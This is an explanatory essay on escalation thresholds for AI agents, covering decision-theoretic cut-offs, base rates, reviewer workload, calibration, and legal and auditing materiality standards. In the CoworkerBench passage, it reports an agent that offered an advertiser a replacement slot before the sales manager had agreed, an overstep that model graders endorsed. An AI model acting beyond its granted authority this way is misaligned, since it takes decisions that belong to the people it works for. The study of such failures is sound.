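# Teaching AI systems to judge what is important enough to escalate

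## What it means to escalate, and what each kind of error costs

Escalation means passing a matter to a person, or to a higher level of review, instead of settling it or letting it pass. A junior auditor might escalate an odd ledger entry, a nurse might escalate a change in a patient's breathing, and a bank clerk might escalate a transfer that looks like money laundering. AI systems that work on someone's behalf face the same choice, and most of what they come across does not deserve anyone's attention. The escalation threshold is the level of probability, severity or both above which a matter goes to a person. If the threshold is too low, the system over-flags and takes up people's time with matters that did not need them, and if it is too high, the system under-flags and fails to pass on matters that did.

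Suppose an AI assistant checks a company's incoming invoices against its purchase orders. A supplier agreed to deliver printer paper for $4,000 but has billed $4,180. The assistant can correct the amount and pay $4,000, pay the full $4,180 and leave a note in the file, or stop and call someone in accounts.

### Three grounds for escalating

One reason to escalate is doubt. If a scan is poor, what the assistant has read as an 8 may be a 0, and a cleaner copy would settle it. Some doubts also matter more than others. Lonkar (2026) points out in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that the usual error rates for document readers count characters, so a wrong letter in a description weighs about as much as a slip that turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. Lonkar proposes separate limits on errors in amounts, signs and identifiers, so that a good overall score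 cannot offset those errors.

Now suppose the scan is perfect and the assistant is certain, correctly, that the bill is $180 too high. The invoice doesn't show whether that matters. The contract may allow a fuel surcharge, or the supplier may have added a few percent to every bill since spring, making the $180 the first sign of a larger overcharge. An assistant can be sure of the error and still misjudge its importance, and rechecking the arithmetic will not help.

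Often only the people who run a business know what counts as significant. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models handle this when they build agents for simulated business clients. One client wants an agent that reviews supplier invoices and flags those "a human should stop and review". The client reveals the rule only when asked, and the examples available during construction leave out several types of fault. The scoring gives separate weight to the share of flaggable invoices that the agent catches, because a miss is the more serious error in this work. Two human engineers, working with an AI assistant, each scored 0.99 out of 1 and rated the task fairly easy. Three agents built by Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.72, and their scores varied widely. The newer Claude Opus 5 reached 97% in one configuration, even when only the worst of three builds counted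 for each invoice, but 26% in another. The uneven results may partly reflect how well the models question the client. Across all seven tasks in the benchmark, people drew out 83% of the clients' requirements, while the best model drew out 65%.

A model's judgments of importance can be consistent without matching those of the people who have to act. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) had 13 models summarise technical documents at lengths from 200 words down to 10, and recorded which information the models kept. Each model made nearly the same choices from run to run, but the average correlation between its choices and the importance ratings of 18 domain experts was never above 0.35, where 1 would mean the same ranking. Asking models to rate importance directly produced somewhat better agreement, with a correlation of 0.53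 for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing what to include in a summary is different from deciding what deserves someone's time.

The assistant may also read the bill and judge its significance correctly, but still have to escalate because it lacks the authority to decide. Perhaps only the purchasing manager is allowed to pay a supplier less than it billed. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, describes a procurement agent that tries to place a $45,000 order with a verified supplier. The order is irreversible and exceeds the agent's $10,000 limit, so it needs approval no matter how much evidence the agent has about the supplier. It goes to the supply chain manager, who approves it.

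Agents are less reliable at recognising such limits than at doing the work itself. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) graded what agents did in simulated workdays, with other language models playing their colleagues. Eleven frontier models passed 92.8% of the checks that depended only on the task and 69.7% of those that depended on the agent's relationship to other people. In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a show that carries an advertiser's commercials. The best agent rebuilt the schedule and informed everyone, but in two of three runs it also offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed.

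The failure was hard to notice without the grading criteria. Five models read those two workdays without them, and in all 30 readings the model approved of how the agent had handled the day. In 19 of them, the model described the offer and endorsed it. Longer reasoning didn't help much either. At higher effort, agents had 30% fewer failures to do something required, but only 10% fewer failures to hold back.

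Practical rules often tell an agent to escalate when any one of several conditions is met. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) would have an agent escalate when its estimated chance of success falls below a set level, when the action is irreversible, or when the cost exceeds its spending limit. The person who receives the flag then cannot tell which condition triggered it unless the system also records the reason. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) has a similar requirement. An agent that declines to act must declare a category, such as insufficient evidence, policy conflict or authority boundary. This record is useful because each kind of problem needs a different remedy. Better evidence, such as a clearer scan, resolves doubt but does not improve the agent's judgment of what is significant, and neither improvement would give it permission to do something like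 pay less than the full amount of a bill.

### When a flag is worth its cost

For significance, decision theory supplies a rule. Let *p* be the probability that the matter is significant, *L* the loss that a flag would avert if it is, and *c* the cost of the flag, chiefly the time of the person who reads it. Without a flag the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a flag that loss disappears and the cost *c* takes its place. So the flag pays when

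*p* × *L* > *c*, or equally *p* > *c* / *L*.

The threshold is *c* / *L*. Its inverse, *L* / *c*, is the cost ratio, or how many times worse a miss is than an escalation. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies this threshold to answers that someone may review before release. If an answer has a 0.30 chance of containing a fault, review is worthwhile when it costs 0.20 of the loss it prevents, but not when it costs 0.40.

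In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz worked out this idea in the 1990s for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar. He assigned a value to each of the four combinations of whether the program acts and whether the user wants it to. The expected values of acting and of not acting are straight lines when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, and the threshold is the probability at which they cross. It equals the harm of a needless action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a needed one.

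Doctors use the same expression. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) apply it to a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They score each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm: 5 for operating on a benign tumour, 95 for an undetected cancer and 15 for a detected one. Detection therefore has a benefit of 80, and the threshold for intervening is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. This is equivalent to *c* / *L*. When every flag incurs *c*, a needed flag has a net benefit of *L* − *c*, so the threshold is *c* / (*c* + *L* − *c*), which simplifies to *c* / *L*.

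In the invoice example, suppose a flag takes ten minutes of a clerk's time, worth $10, and that if the overcharge is the start of a pattern, the company will lose $400 before anyone else notices. The threshold for flagging is then $10 / $400, or 2.5%. If the assistant puts the chance of a pattern at 5%, the expected loss is $20, so the flag is worth sending. At 1%, the expected loss is $4, so a note in the file is enough.

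None of these numbers belongs to the discrepancy alone. The table keeps the probability at 5% and changes the surroundings.

| Situation | Cost of a flag | Loss averted | Threshold | Flag at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk reads the flag | $10 | $400 | 2.5% | Yes |
| The finance director reads it | $60 | $400 | 15% | No |
| A larger firm, with forty sites on the same price list | $10 | $16,000 | 0.06% | Yes |
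| A later audit would recover three quarters of the money | $10 | $100 | 10% | No |

A larger firm can also push the threshold the other way. If the question is whether an error distorts the company's accounts as a whole, $400 may matter for a corner shop but not for a multinational. The last row shows why irreversible actions call for a lower threshold. A flag today averts all of the damage if nobody can repair it later, but only the irreparable part if somebody can. Horvitz similarly notes that a needless interruption does more harm when the user is deep in other work, which raises the threshold, and that missed help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it.

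The rule above assumes that the reviewer never errs. Lonkar drops that assumption for figures that a machine has extracted from documents. If the machine is right with probability *q* and the reviewer still gets a share *r* of cases wrong, review is worthwhile only when *q* is below 1 − *r* − *c* / *L*. With the clerk's costs from above and a reviewer who errs in 1% of cases, the chance of a machine error has to exceed 3.5%, instead of 2.5%, for review to be worthwhile.

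The probability at which a system should escalate depends on whether it is resolving a doubt or reporting something significant. Horvitz's scheme has two thresholds. LookOut does nothing below the lower one, opens the calendar above the upper one, and asks in between. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, similarly divide a doctor's choices into withholding treatment, testing further and treating. Asking belongs at intermediate probabilities because its purpose is to resolve a doubt. Flagging something significant belongs at high probabilities, since the case for telling someone grows stronger as it becomes more likely that the supplier is overbilling. When the probability is instead that the model's own prediction is right, escalation belongs at the low end. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) have the model hand over when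 that probability is too low.

An agent should not weigh the costs of escalating a decision it lacks the authority to make. If it has a $10,000 limit, it should not calculate whether a particular $45,000 order is worth the manager's time, because whoever set the limit already weighed the costs for all orders.

### Rare cases and false flags

Most invoices are fine, which lowers the chance that a flagged invoice contains something significant. Suppose a company processes 10,000 invoices and 1% of them (the base rate), or 100, contain something significant. The assistant flags 90% of the significant invoices (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

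The system flags 90 of the 100 significant invoices and misses 10. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900, so the clerk receives 585 flags. Its precision, the share of flags that are significant, is only about 15%, even though it handles about 95% of all invoices correctly.

Precision is low mainly because significant invoices are rare. If only one invoice in a thousand were significant, the same assistant's precision would drop below 2%, while at one in ten it would rise to 67%. At the original base rate, the assistant would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.9% to reach 50% precision. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting intruders in computer networks, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

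Tests can hide the problem because many use equal numbers of good and bad cases, since rare cases are expensive to collect. On such a test, the invoice assistant would show a precision of about 95%. In real use, the same assistant's precision would drop to 15%.

A precision of 15% is not necessarily bad, though. Reading 585 flags costs $5,850 at the clerk's rate, and the 90 true ones avert $36,000. If the finance director has to read them, the cost rises to $35,100, which leaves almost no gain. Precision should be judged against the reader's threshold, and 15.4% is far above the clerk's 2.5% but barely above the director's 15%. That precision is also an average over flags that probably range from a 40% chance of being true to a 1% chance, and the system should not send the 1% flags to anyone.

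### Limited attention

The calculation assigns each flag the same fixed cost, regardless of how many there are. But at ten minutes each, 585 flags take more than 97 hours to review. A clerk with 40 hours can review only 240 of them and, if they arrive in random order, will find about 37 of the 100 significant invoices. The assistant and clerk together therefore have a sensitivity of about 37%, even though the assistant's own sensitivity is still 90%.

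Once the queue is full, each new flag displaces another. Ten minutes spent on an average flag from this queue averts about $62 of expected loss, so ten minutes is now worth $62 instead of $10. A new flag has to be at least as valuable as the one it displaces, which raises the threshold for adding one from 2.5% to about 15%. Wynants and colleagues note that a false positive in medicine does more harm where waiting lists are long, because it delays treatment for a patient who needs it.

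*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses such a queue mathematically. Several agents each lack a piece of information. They can search for it, continue with other parts of their task, or put a question to one shared person, who is available now and then and answers one question at a time. The model assigns separate costs to the interruption, the time an answer takes and every period in which a task remains unfinished. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that considers each agent separately is optimal, since the right moment to ask depends on which other questions are waiting. It also depends on more than how uncertain the agent is. An agent with other work to do may do best to ask early and carry on while it waits. Their method, which estimates how much each pair of tasks delay one another, lowered costs by 18 to 31% on average compared with three standard rules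 for when to ask, over 864 synthetic cases. Some companies already make a cruder adjustment. At the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, which Wang and colleagues cite, staff can change the escalation thresholds that customer-service agents follow when they are short-handed.

In that model, the person always answers correctly, however many questions came before. Real reviewers tire and start to skim. This is called alert fatigue, and it happens with both hospital alarms and coding agents' approval prompts. It can make a more sensitive system perform worse. Suppose the clerk, faced with 585 flags, recognises only 60% of the 90 significant ones, or 54. An assistant with a higher threshold might send 170 flags, of which 70 are significant. If the clerk reads these carefully and recognises 90% of the significant ones, the company catches 63. These numbers are invented, but they show why a designer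 has to consider the reviewer when setting the threshold.

### Ranking cases and setting the cut-off

An escalating system has to rank cases by significance and set a cut-off above which it escalates them, two jobs that are easily confused. A common measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen significant case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen insignificant one. Because AUC measures only the ranking, a system with an excellent AUC can still have a useless cut-off.

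The ovarian tumour model shows how much the choice of cut-off matters. Wynants and colleagues report its sensitivity and false positives at several cut-offs, for data in which 41% of tumours were malignant. Per 1,000 such patients, a cut-off of 6% misses about 8 cancers and sends about 230 women with benign tumours for intervention. A cut-off of 50% misses about 98 cancers and sends about 59 women with benign tumours for intervention. The model and its ranking of patients are the same at both cut-offs. Using the weights given earlier to the two errors, the higher cut-off does more than four times as much harm. An analyst who picked the cut-off with the fewest total errors would have chosen 31% and assumed, probably without noticing, that a missed cancer is no worse than an unnecessary operation.

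Any cut-off implies a judgement about how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and that judgement can be worked out from the cut-off. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* does this for a suggested rule that patients start on statins at a cardiovascular risk of 7.5%. The rule makes sense if failing to treat someone who needed it is about 12 times worse than treating someone who did not. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a more open procedure, in which clinicians see the number of alerts, the precision and the sensitivity at several cut-offs and choose among them. This lets them take the reviewers' workload into account, but their choice still implies how much worse one error is than the other, even if nobody writes it down.

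A threshold works as intended only if the assistant's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often things prove true. Of all invoices to which the assistant assigns a 5% chance of overbilling, about 5% should turn out to be overbilled. An assistant that always reported a tenth of the true probability would rank invoices just as well, but with a threshold of 2.5% it would not escalate any invoice whose true probability was under 25%. For escalation, the threshold itself must also be calibrated to the costs of each kind of error.

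In principle, probability depends only on the evidence and the threshold only on the costs of errors, but language models do not reliably keep the two separate. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI code reviewers for the probability that a proposed software change would fail its tests. They then changed only the stated costs and the threshold that follows from them, so that accepting a bad change went from being as costly as rejecting a good one to ten times as costly. The reported probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction. Much of that was ordinary variation between runs, but the movement was 2 to 7 points larger than when the same prompt was repeated, and this excess was clear for three of the four reviewers. In cases where a separate monitor had raised no warning, one reviewer gave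 the threshold printed in the prompt as its probability in 37 of 80 answers. It never gave that number when the prompt did not contain it.

The distortion increased the reviewers' losses. When Kudum and colleagues used ordinary code to apply the same high-cost rule to the probabilities each reviewer had given under equal costs, losses fell for all four, in one case from 3.53 to 1.08 per issue. Rejecting every change would have given a loss of 1, so the reviewers were still of no use at that cost ratio, but they no longer did much harm. This favours a design that asks the model for an estimate without mentioning costs and applies the cut-off in a few lines of code that someone can inspect.

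### When the experts disagree

All of these measures depend on knowing which cases were truly significant. Sometimes an observable outcome settles this, as when a software change fails its tests. Usually the reference standard, the judgment against which a model's escalation is scored, comes from experts, and experts disagree. In the study by Trienes and colleagues, experts' ratings of the importance of the same information correlated at 0.60 for meeting transcripts, 0.46 for abstracts of clinical trials and 0.16 for discussions in astrophysics papers. A model could hardly agree closely with astrophysicists who agreed so little with one another.

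Reviewers agree more when the question is narrower, but still not completely. Two reviewers of the workdays in *CoworkerBench*, judging separately, gave the same verdict on 90.4% of the checks. Most checks are passes, so two careless reviewers would also agree often. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. After discussion, reviewers agreed on every check in 150 runs, which gives a usable standard, though the verdicts they agreed on could still be wrong. Reviewers and the grading model agreed least about whether an agent had kept something confidential.

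When few cases matter, a high rate of agreement can hide how often two experts disagree about which ones do. Suppose each expert picks 100 of the 10,000 invoices as significant, and 50 are on both lists. They agree on 99% of all invoices, but if one expert's list is treated as correct, the other's sensitivity and precision are both 50%. A model with the same scores might be poor, or it might be as good as a third expert. To find out which, we have to compare its scores with the experts' scores against each other. The comparison must be limited to invoices that at least one expert flagged, because both experts judged the other 9,850 not significant.

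## Materiality in auditing and securities law

Every large set of company accounts contains errors, most of them too small to be important. Auditors, and courts hearing investors' lawsuits, use the concept of materiality to decide which errors and omissions count. A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor's decision. In the invoice example, one company bore all the costs, so its costs could set the threshold. A listed company may have thousands of shareholders who want different things, and the legal test is what a hypothetical reasonable shareholder would want to know.

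### The legal test

American courts still use the materiality test that the U.S. Supreme Court set in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), which now also determines which cyberattacks a listed company must disclose. In 1969 National Industries, which owned 34% of TSC, proposed to take over all of TSC's assets and pay TSC's shareholders in its own securities. The two companies sent the shareholders a statement recommending the deal, and the shareholders approved it. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement left out facts about National's influence over TSC and about how good the terms were.

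An appeals court sided with Northway, counting as material "all facts which a reasonable shareholder might consider important". The Supreme Court thought "might" was too weak and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact need not have changed anyone's vote, but it must have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

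The Court worried that too low a standard would lead to over-flagging, with managers afraid of being sued choosing to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". A company that leaves out something important can owe large damages, while an extra page costs it almost nothing, because the shareholders do the reading. If only the company's own costs counted, *c* / *L* would be close to zero and it should disclose everything. A test based on what readers would find important also takes their effort into account. But because managers control what the statement contains, the Court said that doubts about whether a fact was critical should be resolved in the shareholders' favour.

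The "total mix" means that the importance of a fact depends on what the reader already knows. The statement did not tell TSC's shareholders that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it did tell them that National owned 34% of the shares, no one else owned more than 10%, and five of the ten directors were National's nominees. These facts already showed National's influence, so the Court would not call the omission obviously material. It added that if the statement had left out the 34% stake and the five nominees, no trial would have been needed to find it misleading.

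Investors care about events that may never happen, as well as errors already in the accounts. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned one such event, a merger. Basic Incorporated began merger talks with Combustion Engineering in September 1976. During 1977 and 1978 it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. Then, in December 1978, its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued.

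The Supreme Court judged the materiality of Basic's merger talks by weighing the probability of the merger against its magnitude for the company. Board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers are evidence of probability. Magnitude depends on the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price. The Court rejected Basic's argument that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. That rule would be easy to apply, but the Court saw no connection between such an agreement and what investors find important, and it said any rule that makes a single event decisive will cover too much or too little. It also rejected the claim that early news would mislead people, which, in the words of a lower court, "assumes that investors are nitwits".

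This is the *p* × *L* of the previous section. If Basic's shares were trading at $30 and there was a 10% chance of a deal at $46, the talks were worth $1.60 a share, or about 5% of the price, well before any agreement. At a 1% chance, they were worth 16 cents. The Court did not set the level that the product has to exceed. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, a commentary on the case, asks whether that level is $1 million, $10 million or some other amount. It also points out that jurors estimate the probability after they know the outcome, so they may overestimate it.

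The Court also separated materiality from the duty to disclose. A company may have good reasons to keep merger talks secret, but those reasons bear on whether it must disclose the talks, not on whether the talks matter to investors. The Court rejected the appeals court's view that denying the talks made them material, because a company can also make false statements about unimportant things.

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), Matrixx argued that reports of harm from a drug are material only if they are statistically significant. The company sold Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its sales. According to the shareholders who sued, a doctor told the company in 1999 about patients who had lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, at least one of whom had not had a cold. By September 2003 a researcher at the University of Colorado had seen ten such patients. Matrixx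 nevertheless described Zicam as "poised for growth" in October and forecast an 80% rise in revenue in January. When a news agency reported that the Food and Drug Administration was looking into complaints, the share price fell about 12%, from $13.55 to $11.97.

Matrixx argued that reports of harm are material only when there are enough of them to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so many. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that doctors and regulators act on weaker evidence, so reasonable investors sometimes will too (quoted in the law firm Cooley's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Test for Materiality*). Courts have to look at the source, content and context of the reports. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Noses the Door Open a Bit Wider for Plaintiffs*, it mattered in this case that three reliable medical professionals had reported more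 than ten patients with a very serious condition, and that most of the company's sales came from the product.

A significance test measures only how strong the evidence is for a link between the drug and the harm. It does not measure how much the company could lose or how large the effect is, which medicine judges separately by asking whether a difference is clinically important. If there was a one-in-ten chance that the reports would end sales of Zicam, Matrixx's expected loss was 7% of its revenue, whether or not the link was statistically significant. The Court added that many reports of side effects would not interest a reasonable investor, and its ruling only allowed the lawsuit to go ahead.

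### How auditors turn the test into amounts

A judge looks at a few disputed facts years after the event, but auditors have to decide in advance how thoroughly to search millions of transactions. They can't use the legal test of the reasonable investor to work out how many invoices to check, so they convert it into sums of money.

American auditors of listed companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its standard on materiality, now called AS 2105, first appeared as *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010). Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing, where ISA 320 and ISA 450 set out much the same procedure.

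The auditor first sets an amount for the accounts as a whole, called overall materiality. For a profitable company, 5% of pre-tax profit is a common starting point, so a company with a pre-tax profit of $100 million might have an overall materiality of $5 million. Some items need a lower amount because investors are sensitive to them. One example is business a company does with its own directors, which may involve a conflict of interest.

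The auditor then sets a lower figure for planning the detailed tests. ISA 320 calls it performance materiality and the PCAOB calls it tolerable misstatement. Auditors need it because errors add up and tests miss some of them. If the tests caught only errors above $5 million, two errors of $3 million could go undetected and leave the accounts wrong by $6 million. Many auditors set the figure at 50% to 75% of overall materiality, which here might be $3.5 million.

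ISA 450 also requires auditors to list the errors they find during the audit, except those that are "clearly trivial". The cutoff for "clearly trivial" is often around 5% of overall materiality, or $250,000 in the example. It is meant to be far below the point at which an error might matter, and if auditors are unsure whether an error is clearly trivial, they list it.

| Level | Amount in the example | Use |
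|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | $5 million | Judging whether the accounts as a whole are wrong |
| Performance materiality | $3.5 million | Deciding how much to test |
| Clearly trivial | $250,000 | Leaving errors off the list |

The auditor shows management every error on the list and asks for corrections. Errors that management declines to correct go to the audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the audit. In American audits, the auditor must also make sure the committee discusses why these errors are considered immaterial. If the remaining errors are material, the auditor cannot give the accounts a clean opinion. An error of $400,000 therefore goes to management even though no one thinks it matters to investors, and it goes no further if management fixes it. The threshold for reporting an error is low when the recipient works closely with the books and can easily correct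 it.

Under American law, an auditor who discovers an illegal act must make sure that the audit committee knows about it, whether or not it has a material effect on the accounts. A small illegal payment can also be material because of its consequences. PCAOB's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment* gives the example of one that could lead to a large liability or loss of revenue. If a $50,000 bribe has a 10% chance of costing the company an $80 million contract, the expected loss is $8 million, well above overall materiality.

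Materiality thresholds can change during the audit. An auditor who planned for a profit of $100 million may find that the company made only $60 million. At 5% of profit, overall materiality drops from $5 million to $3 million, so a $4 million error would now be material. The auditor may also have to do more testing, since the original plan was designed to catch larger errors.

The PCAOB acknowledges in its standard that auditors cannot ordinarily design tests to find errors that are material for qualitative reasons alone. Auditors testing for errors above $3.5 million will find a $50,000 bribe only by luck or because someone on the team was alert. They therefore search for errors based on dollar amounts, but once they find one, they have to judge it on everything they know about it.

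### The 5% rule and a $4 million error

In the 1990s some companies used the 5% rule to decide which errors they could get away with. Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complained that they deliberately recorded errors just below a percentage ceiling and then called them immaterial. "Materiality is not a bright line cutoff of three or five percent," he said, as quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*.

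His staff responded in 1999 with the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99). It describes a company whose errors overstate its net income by 4%. Management and the auditor conclude that the accounts can stand because nothing is off by more than 5%. The staff disagree. They accept a percentage as a first step, but write that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The bulletin gives the staff's views and is not a rule of the Commission. The SEC's chief accountant at the time described it as a reminder that contained nothing new.

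A 5% threshold is not enough on its own. Suppose that $4 million of the company's $100 million pre-tax profit came from a shipment that it recorded as sold in December but did not send until January. The company has 50 million shares and pays tax at 25%, so it reports earnings of $1.50 a share, which is what analysts had forecast. Without the error, which is 4% of reported pre-tax profit, earnings would have been $1.44 a share and the company would have missed the forecast.

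Hiding a missed forecast is one of nine reasons the SEC staff list for why a small error may be material. Most of the others could apply to the same shipment. If last year's pre-tax profit was $98 million, the error turns a 2% fall into a 2% rise. If a loan agreement requires a profit of at least $97 million, the error hides a breach that could let the bank demand repayment. It could also hide a failure to meet a regulator's minimum. Managers may get a bonus for reaching $100 million. The shipment may also belong to a small division that management has presented as the company's future, or it may conceal an unlawful transaction.

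The staff also list errors that turn a loss into a profit. Such an error is always larger than the reported profit, so it can never be under 5% of that profit. But auditors often measure errors against revenue instead when profits are close to zero, and the error can be a tiny percentage of revenue.

The remaining consideration is how precisely anyone can measure the item. Whether a shipment left the warehouse in December is a matter of fact. But if the $4 million came from an estimate of future warranty claims, and experts could defend any figure within a $10 million range, it would be hard to say the accounts were wrong at all.

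The SEC staff treat intent as evidence that an error is material, although intent alone does not make it so. Managers who move $4 million into December presumably expect investors to notice the difference. For the same reason, an error of 4.8% deserves more suspicion at a company whose managers know that the auditor uses a 5% threshold. A deliberate error can also be illegal even if it is immaterial, because American law separately requires listed companies to keep reasonably accurate books.

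The staff also warn against letting errors cancel out. If revenue and expenses are both $20 million too high, profit is correct, but a material error in revenue still misleads investors. Small errors can also build up, so an uncorrected error of $2 million a year becomes $6 million after three years.

### The same error in a different company

Suppose instead that analysts had forecast $1.30 a share. The company beats the forecast with or without the December shipment. Last year's profit was $80 million, so profit has grown strongly either way. No loan, bonus or regulatory requirement depends on the difference, the division is ordinary, and the error happened because a warehouse clerk misread a date. An auditor could now reasonably call the error immaterial.

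Both versions contain the same accounting mistake, with the same amount and percentage. The error is far above the clearly trivial level, so the auditor lists it and asks management to correct it. If management refuses, the auditor can accept the uncorrected accounts only in the harmless version.

The table starts from the harmless version and changes one circumstance at a time.

| Circumstance | Without the $4 million error | Likely judgment |
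|---|---|---|
| Forecast of $1.30 a share | Beats the forecast by 14 cents | Immaterial |
| Forecast of $1.50 a share | Misses the forecast by 6 cents | Material |
| Loan requires a profit of $60 million | No breach | Immaterial |
| Loan requires a profit of $97 million | Breach | Material |
| Last year's profit was $80 million | Growth of 20% instead of 25% | Probably immaterial |
| Last year's profit was $98 million | A fall instead of a rise | Probably material |

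The two loan rows show why a checklist isn't enough. Both companies have a loan agreement with a profit requirement, but the error affects compliance at only one of them. To tell them apart, the auditor has to work out what profit would have been without the error and compare it with the requirement in the loan agreement, which is outside the accounts.

### How far auditors agree

If materiality depends so much on circumstances, competent auditors will sometimes disagree about it. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting standards, considered this when it decided against a general numerical guide. According to SEC staff, the board had two studies that seemed to contradict each other. One found that auditors' judgments of materiality lacked uniformity, while the other suggested that a rule of thumb of 5 to 10% of net income was widely used.

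The company in the example has a net income of $75 million, so the rule of thumb gives a materiality threshold anywhere from $3.75 million to $7.5 million. Two auditors at opposite ends of that range would both be following the rule, and both could be right, but they would disagree about whether any error in between is material.

The large firms' manuals have since become more alike. *Materiality Guidance of the Major Public Accounting Firms* (Eilifsen and Messier, 2015) compared the guidance of the eight largest American firms and found that they calculated overall materiality from similar figures and at similar percentages. But overall materiality is the amount used to plan an audit. Auditors from two of those firms could start from the same $5 million and still disagree about the December shipment, because they consider the forecast, the loan and the bonus only later.

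Judges also disagree about materiality. In *Basic*, the trial court held that any misstatements were immaterial as a matter of law. The appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court then rejected both courts' standards. In *TSC*, the appeals court found the omissions so plainly material that no trial was needed, and the Supreme Court reversed without dissent.

The law allows for such disagreement. A judge may declare an omission material without a trial only if it is so obviously important that "reasonable minds cannot differ". Otherwise, a jury or another finder of fact decides. Someone testing an AI system could similarly score its answers as right or wrong only on clear cases. On contested ones, it makes more sense to ask several experts and check whether the system's answer falls within the range of theirs.

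### What researchers have tested in language models

As with the overbilled invoice, finding an error and judging whether it matters are separate tasks, and here they also require different information. Someone can find the December shipment by comparing the sales ledger with the delivery records. To judge its importance, they need the analysts' forecast, the loan agreement and last year's results, which don't show when the goods left the warehouse. Recent tests of language models on company filings have mostly measured how well the models find problems.

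*FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from real letters in which SEC staff asked companies to improve their filings, mostly before an initial public offering. For example, a company might have attributed its 40% revenue growth to strong demand without explaining what drove that demand. One agent plays the regulator and looks for such gaps without seeing the real letter. Another plays the company's lawyer, asks for missing facts and revises the filing. A separate language model then checks whether the final documents meet the SEC staff's requests.

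The test covers 380 rounds of review at 96 companies, with 6,099 separate requirements. The best configuration met 27.96% of the requirements and resolved 20.75% of the staff's comments in full. It kept notes on how to do the work and updated them after each batch of cases. Without this, the agents met 24.28% of the requirements. But these scores combine several skills, since an agent can fail by overlooking the gap, never obtaining the missing fact, or putting the revision in the wrong document.

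FilingLoop involves some judgment of importance. In a typical round, the reference list contains only four comments on a whole filing, so an agent that raises the same points has picked out what a regulator thought worth asking about. But a request from the SEC staff does not mean that the omission was legally material. The scoring also measures under-flagging much better than over-flagging. Zhang and colleagues count unfounded concerns separately, but they do not treat an extra concern as an error if it has a basis in the filing. An agent could therefore add a hundred trivial but accurate points to the four important ones without losing accuracy. The test also contains no clean filings. Zhang and colleagues reasonably left out 93 final rounds because the end of a review does not prove that a filing has no remaining faults, but as a result no agent has to recognise when there is nothing worth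 raising.

In *VERA-8B*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a small language model to read a company's filing and flag up to nine kinds of audit risk, such as weak internal controls, doubtful revenue or a threat to the company's survival. For each flag, the model must quote a passage from the filing and explain how it supports the flag. If it finds no support for any flag, it abstains.

The training depends on a rule for what counts as evidence. For a passage *e* and a risk category *k*, Liu and Chen write it as

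*G*ₖ(*e*) = *q*(*e*) × *s*ₖ(*e*) × *v*ₖ(*e*) × (1 − *z*(*e*)).

Here *q* indicates whether the quotation is exact, *s* whether its section and context fit the category, and *v* whether it supports the risk. The last factor excludes problems that the company describes as past or already fixed. The evidence counts only if *G* equals 1, so a passage that fails any check is excluded. A filing can therefore mention a "material weakness" several times without being flagged, if the company is describing one that it has since fixed.

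The model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 95% for deciding whether a filing contained any of the risks and 88% for identifying which ones. Only 3% of its claims lacked support. Liu and Chen note that in earlier work, even strong general models were inconsistent at auditing tasks.

This shows that a small model can learn to find and cite relevant passages reliably. It is weaker evidence that the model can judge materiality, because in many of these passages someone else has already done so. When a company writes that its internal controls were ineffective, management has weighed the weakness and decided it was serious. The model only has to recognise that conclusion in the text, not reach it from the facts. The training examples also come from Liu and Chen's rulebook, so a high score means the model applies those rules well, but auditors might still disagree with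 the result.

Abstention in VERA-8B also mixes two of the grounds for escalating. The training examples teach the model to abstain whenever a filing lacks acceptable evidence, whether nothing is wrong or the evidence is worrying but incomplete. An audit partner would treat these cases very differently, because the first needs no attention and the second may need more than a filing with a well-documented but minor problem.

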